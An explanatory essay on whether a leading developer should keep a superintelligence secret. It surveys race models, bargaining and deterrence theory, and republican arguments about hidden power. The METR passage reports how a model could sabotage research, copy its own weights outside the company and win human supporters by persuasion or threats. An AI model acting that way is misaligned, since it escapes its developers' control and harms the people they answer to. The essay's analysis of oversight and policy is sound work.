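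Bostrom doubts that many AI systems of similar strength would make a close race safer by restraining one another. If developers share their code, their systems may share the same flaw. Competition among the systems might not protect people either. Our ancestors competed with one another constantly, but this did little to protect other human-like species.

All of this supports having a lead, which does not require hiding the system. A company could announce that it had built a superintelligence, secure the code and weights, and spend six months on safety. Hiding the system's existence would help only if the news itself made rivals catch up faster, perhaps because investors gave them more money or because they learned which approach works.

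### How much they disagree

Bostrom does not recommend general secrecy. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also favours openness about a project's goals and governance, partly because rivals who expect to benefit from the project's success have less reason to cut corners on safety.

Bostrom even offers an argument for Kokotajlo's side. Developers get plenty of feedback about whether their system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may correct this optimism. He compares this to the dispute between flu researchers who make viruses more transmissible to study them and epidemiologists who question whether they should. He allows that an exceptionally careful team might do worse by letting in less careful outsiders, but warns that most teams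 will consider themselves exceptional whether or not they are.

Bostrom thinks that disclosing capabilities and expected progress could help society prepare and supervise developers, but could also intensify the race between them, as it does in one formal model. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) slightly oversimplifies his position by summarising it as favouring openness about strategy, such as goals and forecasts, while seeing long-term danger in openness about technical details.

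| What a developer might disclose | Bostrom | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | Sharing code is dangerous late in a race | Keep the weights away from terrorists |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Share them, if little else gets out | Publish a safety case and keep it current |
| Goals and governance | Generally disclose them | Let the public watch and criticise the decision-makers |
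| Access for outside safety researchers | Give it, if it reveals little that is sensitive | Give monitored access to at least 10,000 |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed effects | Publish the best internal test scores |

They mainly disagree about whether a developer should announce what its system can do, and perhaps about how many outsiders should study it. Much depends on how rivals would react. Hiding the system gains the developer little time if rivals are already racing as hard as they can or have learned of it from spies. But if rivals are moving slowly because they think superintelligence is decades away, an announcement could deprive the developer of the six months it needs.

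Even in that case, the leader could tell some outsiders without telling its rivals. Stix and colleagues recommend sharing a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. That would involve far fewer critics than Kokotajlo wants, but would also give rivals less information. Neither Bostrom's argument nor Kokotajlo's supports hiding a superintelligence from every independent safety researcher.

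### A finished model is already dangerous

Bostrom's leader finishes its AI and then spends six months making it safe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this period would itself be risky, because a powerful AI can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Crash tests, by contrast, protect the people who buy a car, so it is enough to do them before the car goes on sale.

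The most obvious danger is theft, which remains possible as long as the company keeps the model's weights, even if it stops using the model. A theft during the six months of safety work would end the leader's lead and give the thief a superintelligence without controls. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for something they haven't heard of. That protection is weakest against a government with spies inside the company, which may also be the thief best able to run the model.

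Employees could also misuse the model, or the model could act on its own. METR's examples of what a model could do include sabotaging research, copying its weights to computers outside the company, and recruiting human supporters by persuasion or threats. Some of this could happen during training, before the company runs its final tests. Delaying the release therefore reduces the danger only if the company also secures the weights and restricts what the model can do. If staff keep using the model for research during the delay, the company still risks losing control of it.

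METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use closely and protect whistleblowers. It does not ask them to publish everything immediately. METR thinks developers could treat dangerous capabilities much as security researchers often treat software flaws, which they report to the people who can fix them before telling the public.

### Whether a hidden lead would go to safety

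Bostrom shows that a leader with enough time could make its system safer, but not that it would. A developer could use the same six months to build a more powerful system. Kokotajlo expects the leaders to do this, keeping their AGI secret while they use it to automate research and rapidly create its successors. If they hid the system because they feared that somebody would slow them down, they are unlikely to slow down by choice.

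The best evidence about what a leader would do comes from Anthropic, which says more than most companies about when it would wait. It once pledged to stop training if its models' capabilities far outran its safety measures. In 2026 it dropped the pledge, and an executive said that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This illustrates Bostrom's argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another of Anthropic's reasons, which was that the company had an incentive not to declare that its models had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

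Anthropic replaced the pledge with a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as long as necessary to contain the risk of catastrophe, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. But it admits it will often lack the information to tell whether it is ahead. If every developer hid its best system, none could have clear evidence that it was leading, so a promise to pause while in the lead would never take effect.

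According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

Even so, companies sometimes slow down on their own. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November it announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals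 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones. Lifland's forecasting group estimates that continuing this practice as progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

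Nobody knows how much time the safety work needs. Bostrom chose six months as an illustration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. A lead of a few months is too short by any of these figures. AI could speed up the safety research, but the developer would then be relying on a system it had not yet shown to be aligned.

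A hidden project might also behave differently from Anthropic. Its leaders would find it easier to delay, because no customers would be expecting the system and no investors would ask why it wasn't on sale. But they would get no public credit for delaying, and nobody outside would criticise them if they didn't. The examples from Anthropic show that voluntary delays are possible, but they are weak evidence about what a developer would do in secret.

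Outsiders struggle to verify a delay even when a company announces it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Amodei proposes to address this by having independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies have so far given evaluators less access, partly to protect intellectual property. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would realize this in time.

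To find out whether a developer was using its lead to improve safety, evaluators would need to know when the system reached a dangerous level of capability and what the developer used it for afterwards. They could check whether the developer kept working on a successor during any pause, and how much computing power and staff time went to safety. The most convincing evidence would be a case in which the developer's leaders knew they were ahead, received a worrying safety report and gave up some of their lead to deal with it. To let evaluators collect this evidence, a developer would have to tell them about the system, but it could still keep the system secret from the public and its rivals.

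## How rival developers and states would respond

Whether a developer's secrecy makes the world safer depends partly on how its rivals behave without the information. Bostrom worried that news of a breakthrough would make rivals hurry. But rivals who hear nothing may also hurry if they fear someone else is ahead, and a government with the same fear might attack a data centre. Formal models of both reactions give conflicting results on whether secrecy helps.

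### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

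Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds first, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds first, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the other's by a gap of Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. If the trailing team stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the trailing team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI then works with about that probability. It is indifferent between the two options when

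*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the trailing team to overtake, since taking fewer would add risk for no benefit. If the gap between them is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution (a safety level of 1) and still win.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The trailing team expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Doubling the gap or halving the enmity would reduce the chance of disaster to 20%.

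### Ignorance is safer than secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows any capability, even its own. The percentages below follow from their formulas for two teams. The spread is the range over which capabilities can vary, on a scale where a team gains 1 point by abandoning all its precautions.

| Enmity | Spread of capability | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if both teams know both |
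|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information can increase the danger, and complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. They considered teams in 2013 close to complete ignorance, since those teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer hiding a working superintelligence is far from ignorant, because it knows what it has built.

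The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on the circumstances. When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous if the runner-up is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so public information is riskier. If capabilities vary little and enmity is moderate, public information is safer.

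The model also doesn't include a secret that only one team keeps, but it is easy to extend. If the gap is still 0.2 and enmity is still 0.5, but the trailing team thinks it has no serious rival, that team takes every precaution. The leader can then do the same and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero. If the trailing team instead wrongly suspects that the two are level, it takes no precautions under the formula. The leader then has to reduce its own safety to just under 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80%. In this version, concealment is much safer than openness if nobody suspects anything, but more dangerous than openness if rivals think the race is closer than it is.

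### When luck matters

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The highest score always wins, each team chooses its safety only once, and only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the first assumption by letting luck affect the outcome. If one state's score exceeds the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

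1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*md*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 77% chance if *m* is 6, and near certainty if *m* is 50. As *m* grows, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless leads are highly decisive. In their example, private information becomes safer when *m*, which measures decisiveness, rises above about 6. With public information, competitors can learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut corners. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little even in a close race, so the first effect outweighs the second.

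A race to superintelligence might be very decisive, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research. It would be less decisive if nobody knew which method would work, so the case for secrecy is strongest late in the race, when developers can see how to build a superintelligence.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both a public advance and a secret one. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had allowed to drift. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and its rivals did not start programmes of their own in response. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since other differences between them could explain the outcomes.

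In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also matter. Each side then gets less of the benefit from its own caution, so both take more risks. This version probably fits AI better, because a losing developer's unfinished system could also escape or fall into the wrong hands.

A bigger lead does not always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind refrains from using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier version of that model a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high, the reverse of the formula above. A bitter rival that discovered a large hidden lead might decide it had nothing to lose.

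Experimental evidence on how people respond to falling behind is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other, and falling behind led them to choose less safely. Unsafe choices sped up a participant's progress but raised the chance of a setback if that participant won or tied. Concealing a lead would remove that motive for taking risks. However, participants in the experiment risked only their own setbacks, while the risks of developing a superintelligence would also fall on others.

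### Agreements to slow down

Companies also watch each other and respond over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid all risk by both advancing at speed *g*, and each has a reason to do so if it expects that going faster would make the other start racing immediately.

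The threat to race in response works less well if a firm learns about its rival's progress only after a lag of *L*. A cheating firm can race for that long before its rival responds and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the safe pace as a fraction of top speed. If the safe pace is half of top speed and the lag is six months, the cheater gains the equivalent of three months' work at top speed. It keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing after finding out.

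Fudenberg and Koh find that the effect of a lag in discovering rivals' progress depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low enough, firms race even when the lag is short. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain a safe pace however long the lag. In between, they can cooperate only if the lag is below a certain length. A developer that hid its best system indefinitely would make the lag indefinite, which would rule out cooperation in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

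In the model, a system produces neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. This assumption doesn't fit a superintelligence that its developer uses in secret. Cheating would be more tempting if the developer could profit from the system during the lag, but less tempting if the system could also cause a disaster in that time.

Secrecy also makes it difficult for a cautious developer to show that it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but learn of a rival's decision only after a delay. If the delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster. Shortening the delay does not always help. When each firm is moderately confident that the other is rational, a shorter delay can lead both to wait for the other to stop first. Cooperation returns only when the delay is shorter still.

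### How a secret can cause a war

Governments can respond with force as well as with research. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asks why states fight when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

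A hidden superintelligence could eliminate these settlements. If it secretly raises one state's chance of victory to 95%, that state values war at $95 − $20 = $75 and will accept nothing less. Its rival, which still believes its own chance is 50%, will not accept less than $30. Together they demand $105, but only $100 is available. With these costs, no settlement is possible once the two states' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to more than 140%.

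Fearon points out that ignorance alone does not explain such a war, because the stronger state could reveal its strength and get a better deal. It may stay silent because revealing a capability might help the enemy prepare for it or spoil a surprise attack. An announcement also might not help, since a weak state would make the same claim if words were enough to win concessions.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight. Fearon treats Japan's private knowledge as a substantial part of the explanation for the war.

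This route to war requires a government that knows about the hidden system. If a company concealed a superintelligence from its own government, that government would keep bargaining as if nothing had changed, and its estimates would still agree with its rival's. The danger would begin when one of the two governments found out. If the rival's spies found out first, the company's government might honestly deny that the system existed, and nobody would believe it.

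States may also fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's ideas to superintelligence, treats this as the greater danger. A state about to become dominant can promise to treat its rival well, but the rival cannot enforce the promise afterwards. In the $100 example, the rival can get $30 by fighting today and perhaps nothing by waiting. A public project creates this danger as much as a hidden one. Openness would remove ignorance as a cause of war, but it would also show rivals when they had to act.

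### Why a hidden weapon cannot deter

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country, but tells nobody until an attack is under way. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the story to explain a real problem. A threat deters only those who know about it and believe it, but some military capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them, because the enemy can then fix the weakness they exploit.

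A state with such a capability could keep it secret, but then it would deter nobody. It could announce the capability without proof, but its enemies might suspect a bluff. Or it could demonstrate the capability and risk losing the advantage. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, who found countermeasures, and the Americans took years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

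Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to expose Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. The capability was not unique, and changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviets. According to East German intelligence, the Americans also had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. They did not reveal it, probably because the Soviets could easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

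By this reasoning, the holder of a superintelligence would probably conceal particular methods of attack and might reveal the system itself. Rivals can fix a software flaw once they learn of it, but knowing that a superintelligence exists doesn't let them disable it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can do both, by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. An AI developer could likewise publish a superhuman piece of mathematics without explaining how its system found it. This would prove the system's intelligence, though a foreign general might still doubt that it could win a war.

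Holmes adds that people who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly. The holders of a hidden system would have the same problem if they had to use it in an emergency. Green and Long find that strict secrecy also leaves some policymakers unaware of what their own side can do. A president might provoke a crisis, or give way in one, without knowing that his own country had a superintelligence.

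### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose deterrence through sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project before it finished. They might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try. Fudenberg and Koh cite the proposal as one account of how the United States and China might sustain cooperation.

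A state can sabotage a project only if it knows about it, and the threat of sabotage deters a developer only if the developer expects to be found out. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than this deterrence scheme assumes. Satellites, for example, might not reveal an intelligence explosion that came from better software alone.

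A second difficulty follows from Green and Long's work on secret capabilities. A state's best tools for sabotaging AI would probably be cyberattacks on particular weaknesses. The target might not believe the threat unless the state proved it could carry out these attacks, but that proof would let the target repair the weaknesses. Missiles would make a more credible threat, but using them against a nuclear power could start a much larger war. Damaging a data centre would also achieve little if the developer had copied the system elsewhere.

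Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A developer with billions of dollars invested in its data centres might hold back if it faced even a moderate chance of losing them. But the developer could reduce the chance of sabotage either by abandoning the project or by hiding it better. The threat therefore encourages secrecy unless inspections or spying make a hidden project too likely to fail.

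### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to build a superintelligence are also reasons not to. A state would race because it expected the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and believed that its rivals understood this. But rivals who understand this have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat every army would also be exceptionally dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

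If rivals can steal research from a state racing to build superintelligence, they can keep pace with it, but if they can't, they may attack instead. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely to avoid this dilemma, since rivals could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. Their argument is strongest for a national project that builds new facilities, and weaker for a small group that secretly uses a company's existing ones.

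They describe the choice between racing and restraint with the following payoffs.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| A state that holds back gets | 10 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would do better to race whatever the other did. With the payoffs in this trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

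The result depends on the low payoff for winning a race alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would show restraint. If the lone racer got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks it can build a superintelligence in secret, avoid an attack and control the system would put the payoff above 10, so the appeal of secrecy threatens cooperation.

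Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rational state might still race. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they would choose to build. The two states can avoid this race only if each can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are possible, for much the same reasons that they doubt a project could stay secret.

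### Hidden, discovered or merely suspected

If rivals never discover or suspect the system, they have no reason to race against it or attack it. This is the best case for concealment, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues supports it if the leader uses its freedom to be careful. But a secret system would not deter anyone, and it could still cause a war if a government that knew about it demanded more than its rivals thought that government could win by fighting. The calm would also end if the holders used the system openly.

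Rivals who discover the system before it gives its holders a decisive advantage can still steal or sabotage it, negotiate, or catch up. After that, it would be too late. The developer would have faced the same possible responses if it had announced the system, but its rivals would have had more time and more reason to trust it. Rivals who uncover a secret project don't know how long it has been running or how close it is to success. If they think they have a year, they can try diplomacy and prepare an attack in case diplomacy fails, but if they think they have only a few weeks, they may attack at once.

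The third possibility is that rivals suspect a superintelligence that does not exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two similar misjudgments about weapons. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, but the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a German atomic bomb similarly helped to start the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

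A developer that had no superintelligence would struggle to prove it, and would find this harder if developers generally kept such systems secret. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign company has a superintelligence. If companies announce such systems nine times out of ten, the company's silence reduces the chance to about 1%. If companies always hide them, its silence is no evidence, and the chance remains 10%. Now suppose the government rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a cyberattack that would certainly prevent it at 5. It would attack whenever the chance was above 5%. It would therefore leave the company alone if companies usually announced their systems, but attack if they always hid them, and nine out of ten such attacks would hit a company that had no superintelligence.

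## Whether hidden power would be wrong even if used well

Suppose none of the dangers described so far comes about, and the forty people who control the obedient superintelligence want nothing for themselves. They release cures for diseases through an ordinary-looking laboratory, give good advice to diplomats who don't know where it comes from, and secretly defeat a few laws that they expect to do harm. Everyone else is healthier and safer than before but doesn't know why.

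A secret superintelligence that is used well could count as a catastrophe only by the test of self-government. Whether it does depends on what freedom is and on how much losing it matters to people who never notice the loss.

### Living at someone else's mercy

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares three philosophers' accounts of what makes a choice unfree. According to Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something prevents you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought other people make you less free by closing off any of your options, even ones you wouldn't have chosen. Pettit goes further and imagines a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them but never does. You can go where you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you, so Pettit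 considers you unfree.

Berlin's account condemns some of what the forty people do, because secretly defeating a law closes off an option that voters thought they had. He and Pettit disagree about the people whom the forty leave alone. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and takes the slave as its model of an unfree person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if freedom were only the absence of interference, slaves whose master mostly left them alone would have a good deal of it.

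One person can dominate another without the other knowing. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that people who later learn of such a power will recognise that they were not fully free at the time. He contrasts this with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that the more serious wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, subordination exists only if people register the difference in power. The forty people would therefore subordinate nobody until the secret came out, and announcing it might make matters worse. Anyone who objects to hidden power in itself therefore needs Pettit's idea of domination.

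Pettit requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A strict ban on unchecked power might seem to condemn every society, since enough neighbours acting together could ruin anyone's life. Laws provide much of the protection people need, and social pressure provides some, because the neighbours of a rich bully can shun him. But neither laws nor social pressure work well against people whose power is secret.

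Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's ideas to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that humans would be like the pets of a kind owner. His argument also applies to people who own an obedient superintelligence. He quotes Pettit's earlier view that power is not arbitrary if the people it affects can effectively contest its use. People can't contest a decision they don't know about. Sparrow adds that citizens must be able to stop a government that won't listen, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Disclosing the superintelligence would therefore not be enough to restore freedom if it could defeat every attempt to restrain its owners.

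The holders might limit themselves by building a system that refused to interfere in elections. If they could not undo this, they would have less arbitrary power. But Sparrow's standard requires that rulers be unable to do harm, even if they never want to. Forty people with a superintelligence to help them could probably find a way to retrain it, and nobody outside could check whether they had.

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney extends republican ideas to relations between states. People are insecure under anarchy, where nobody restrains anyone, and also under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. Deudney thinks they have to avoid both at once, and that technology has expanded the area over which they must do so to the whole world. His remedy is a world government based on mutual restraint. In a 2024 article, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican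 constitutionalism to controlling superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the article, point out that a decisive lead could replace anarchy between states with hierarchy. On Deudney's theory, forty benevolent people who secretly ended war would have replaced the insecurity of anarchy with that of hierarchy. Their power would be bounded only if other institutions could stop them, and those institutions can't do that if they don't know the power exists.

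### Plans that depend on secrecy

Unlike Pettit, who objects to the holders' power, Immanuel Kant objects to the concealment. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle cannot be made public. He thought that if a plan would fail once it became known, because everyone would resist it, then it threatened them unjustly.

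The forty people could announce that they keep instructions for making pathogens away from criminals, and most of the public would approve, but they could not announce that they intend to overrule legislatures in secret whenever they know better. The test is not always this clear, because its result depends on how one describes the plan. For example, a police raid fails if the suspects hear about it, but a general policy of surprise raids can be public.

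Kant also saw that passing the publicity test does not prove a plan just. A ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan openly, since nobody can resist it. The holders of a superintelligence could likewise reveal everything once they had a decisive strategic advantage, so publicity protects people only if it comes while they can still object.

John Rawls made publicity a condition of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wanted principles that all citizens could accept, knowing that everyone else accepted them too. Citizens cannot accept rules they have never heard of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* contrasts Kant with the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. On Sidgwick's view, the forty people's secrecy is wrong only if it has bad results.

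In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson starts from the problem that citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies they want will work only if the details stay secret. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) says he located this conflict within "the idea of the democratic process itself". His solution is to keep a policy's content secret but make the decision to keep it secret in public. A legislature could debate whether developers may hide a dangerous system for six months, and which committee they must tell, without knowing whether any such system existed, but the forty people never had this kind of permission.

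The developers might reply that they had no choice but to keep the system secret. The Blog of the APA (2026) questions whether necessity alone makes secrecy legitimate. Its example is Polish leaders who helped with a secret United States programme to seize and transfer terrorism suspects because they considered the American alliance vital to Poland's safety against Russia. The leaders may have been sincere, but Poles who didn't know about the programme could not judge whether it was necessary.

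Thompson was writing about governments, but a company that secretly uses AI to invent medicines has something closer to an ordinary trade secret. The publicity objection becomes much stronger once the company starts to defeat laws, because it is then doing the work of a government. A benevolent holder could avoid most of the objection by only curing diseases. Pettit would still object, since the holder could do more at any time.

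### The argument for an unseen guardian

The best moral defence of the forty people is that the world might not survive without them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Governments could not have prevented every attack, because they cannot watch everyone and no authority can compel all states to cooperate.

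Suppose a million people could build such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one would use it that year is about 63%. Civilisation would therefore probably end within a few years, even if almost everybody were peaceful.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore want somebody to be able to take drastic measures in time if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. They call this conditional stabilization, and their examples include forming a singleton, starting intensive global surveillance and suppressing dangerous knowledge. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, thinks state surveillance would not be enough, because the spread of destructive technology also weakens states' ability to enforce the law. Torres sees a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence as the only plausible escape.

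Neither argument shows that the guardian should be secret. A guardian would have to hide the instructions for the weapon, but could still tell people that it was doing so. Keeping the guardian secret would help if revealing it started a war or allowed terrorists to avoid it. The defence also applies only in an emergency, so it doesn't justify the forty people's power if nobody has drawn a black ball.

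Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would compare the guardian with open competition among developers. Rate a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If competition has a 20% chance of ending in one, its expected loss is 20. Suppose the guardian has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by mistake or misuse, and otherwise leaves people with a loss of *D* because they live under unseen masters. Its expected loss is

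10 + 0.9*D*

This is less than 20 if *D* is below about 11, so with these invented numbers, the guardian is the better choice if domination is less than a ninth as bad as a catastrophe. If the guardian were as risky as competition, it would be no better even for someone who thought domination was harmless.

But the holders could also share control of the system with public institutions. If this carried a 12% risk of catastrophe and left nobody dominated, it would be better than the hidden guardian whenever *D* was above about 2. Comparing the guardian only with unrestrained competition therefore makes it look better than it should. The AI Safety Book describes a similar choice between wide access to powerful AI, which lets more people misuse it, and tight control, which lets a small group lock in its own values. Public institutions could restrict access to the most dangerous abilities without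 leaving the decisions to forty people.

Bostrom and colleagues also give reasons to spread power widely. They think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. In a world run by 40 of its 8 billion people, each person would have one chance in 200 million of being a ruler, and hardly anybody would accept that gamble.

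They also argue that, in fairness, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should receive some of the benefits of a superintelligence, because she would bear some of the risk. The forty people could give her a share, but even if the outcome were good, they would have risked her life without telling her.

Hiding the system would also lead to avoidable deaths if its owners had to release its benefits slowly. Road accidents kill an estimated 1.2 million people a year, according to Bostrom. A superintelligence might design vehicles that prevented most of these deaths, but its owners could not sell them all at once without people wondering how they had done it. Secrecy becomes harder for a benevolent owner to justify the more the system could do for the public.

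### Who would correct the holders

The forty people would sometimes be wrong. If they secretly promoted a bad law, voters would blame the politicians who passed it and elect others. The election wouldn't remove the forty people responsible, who could then advise the new politicians.

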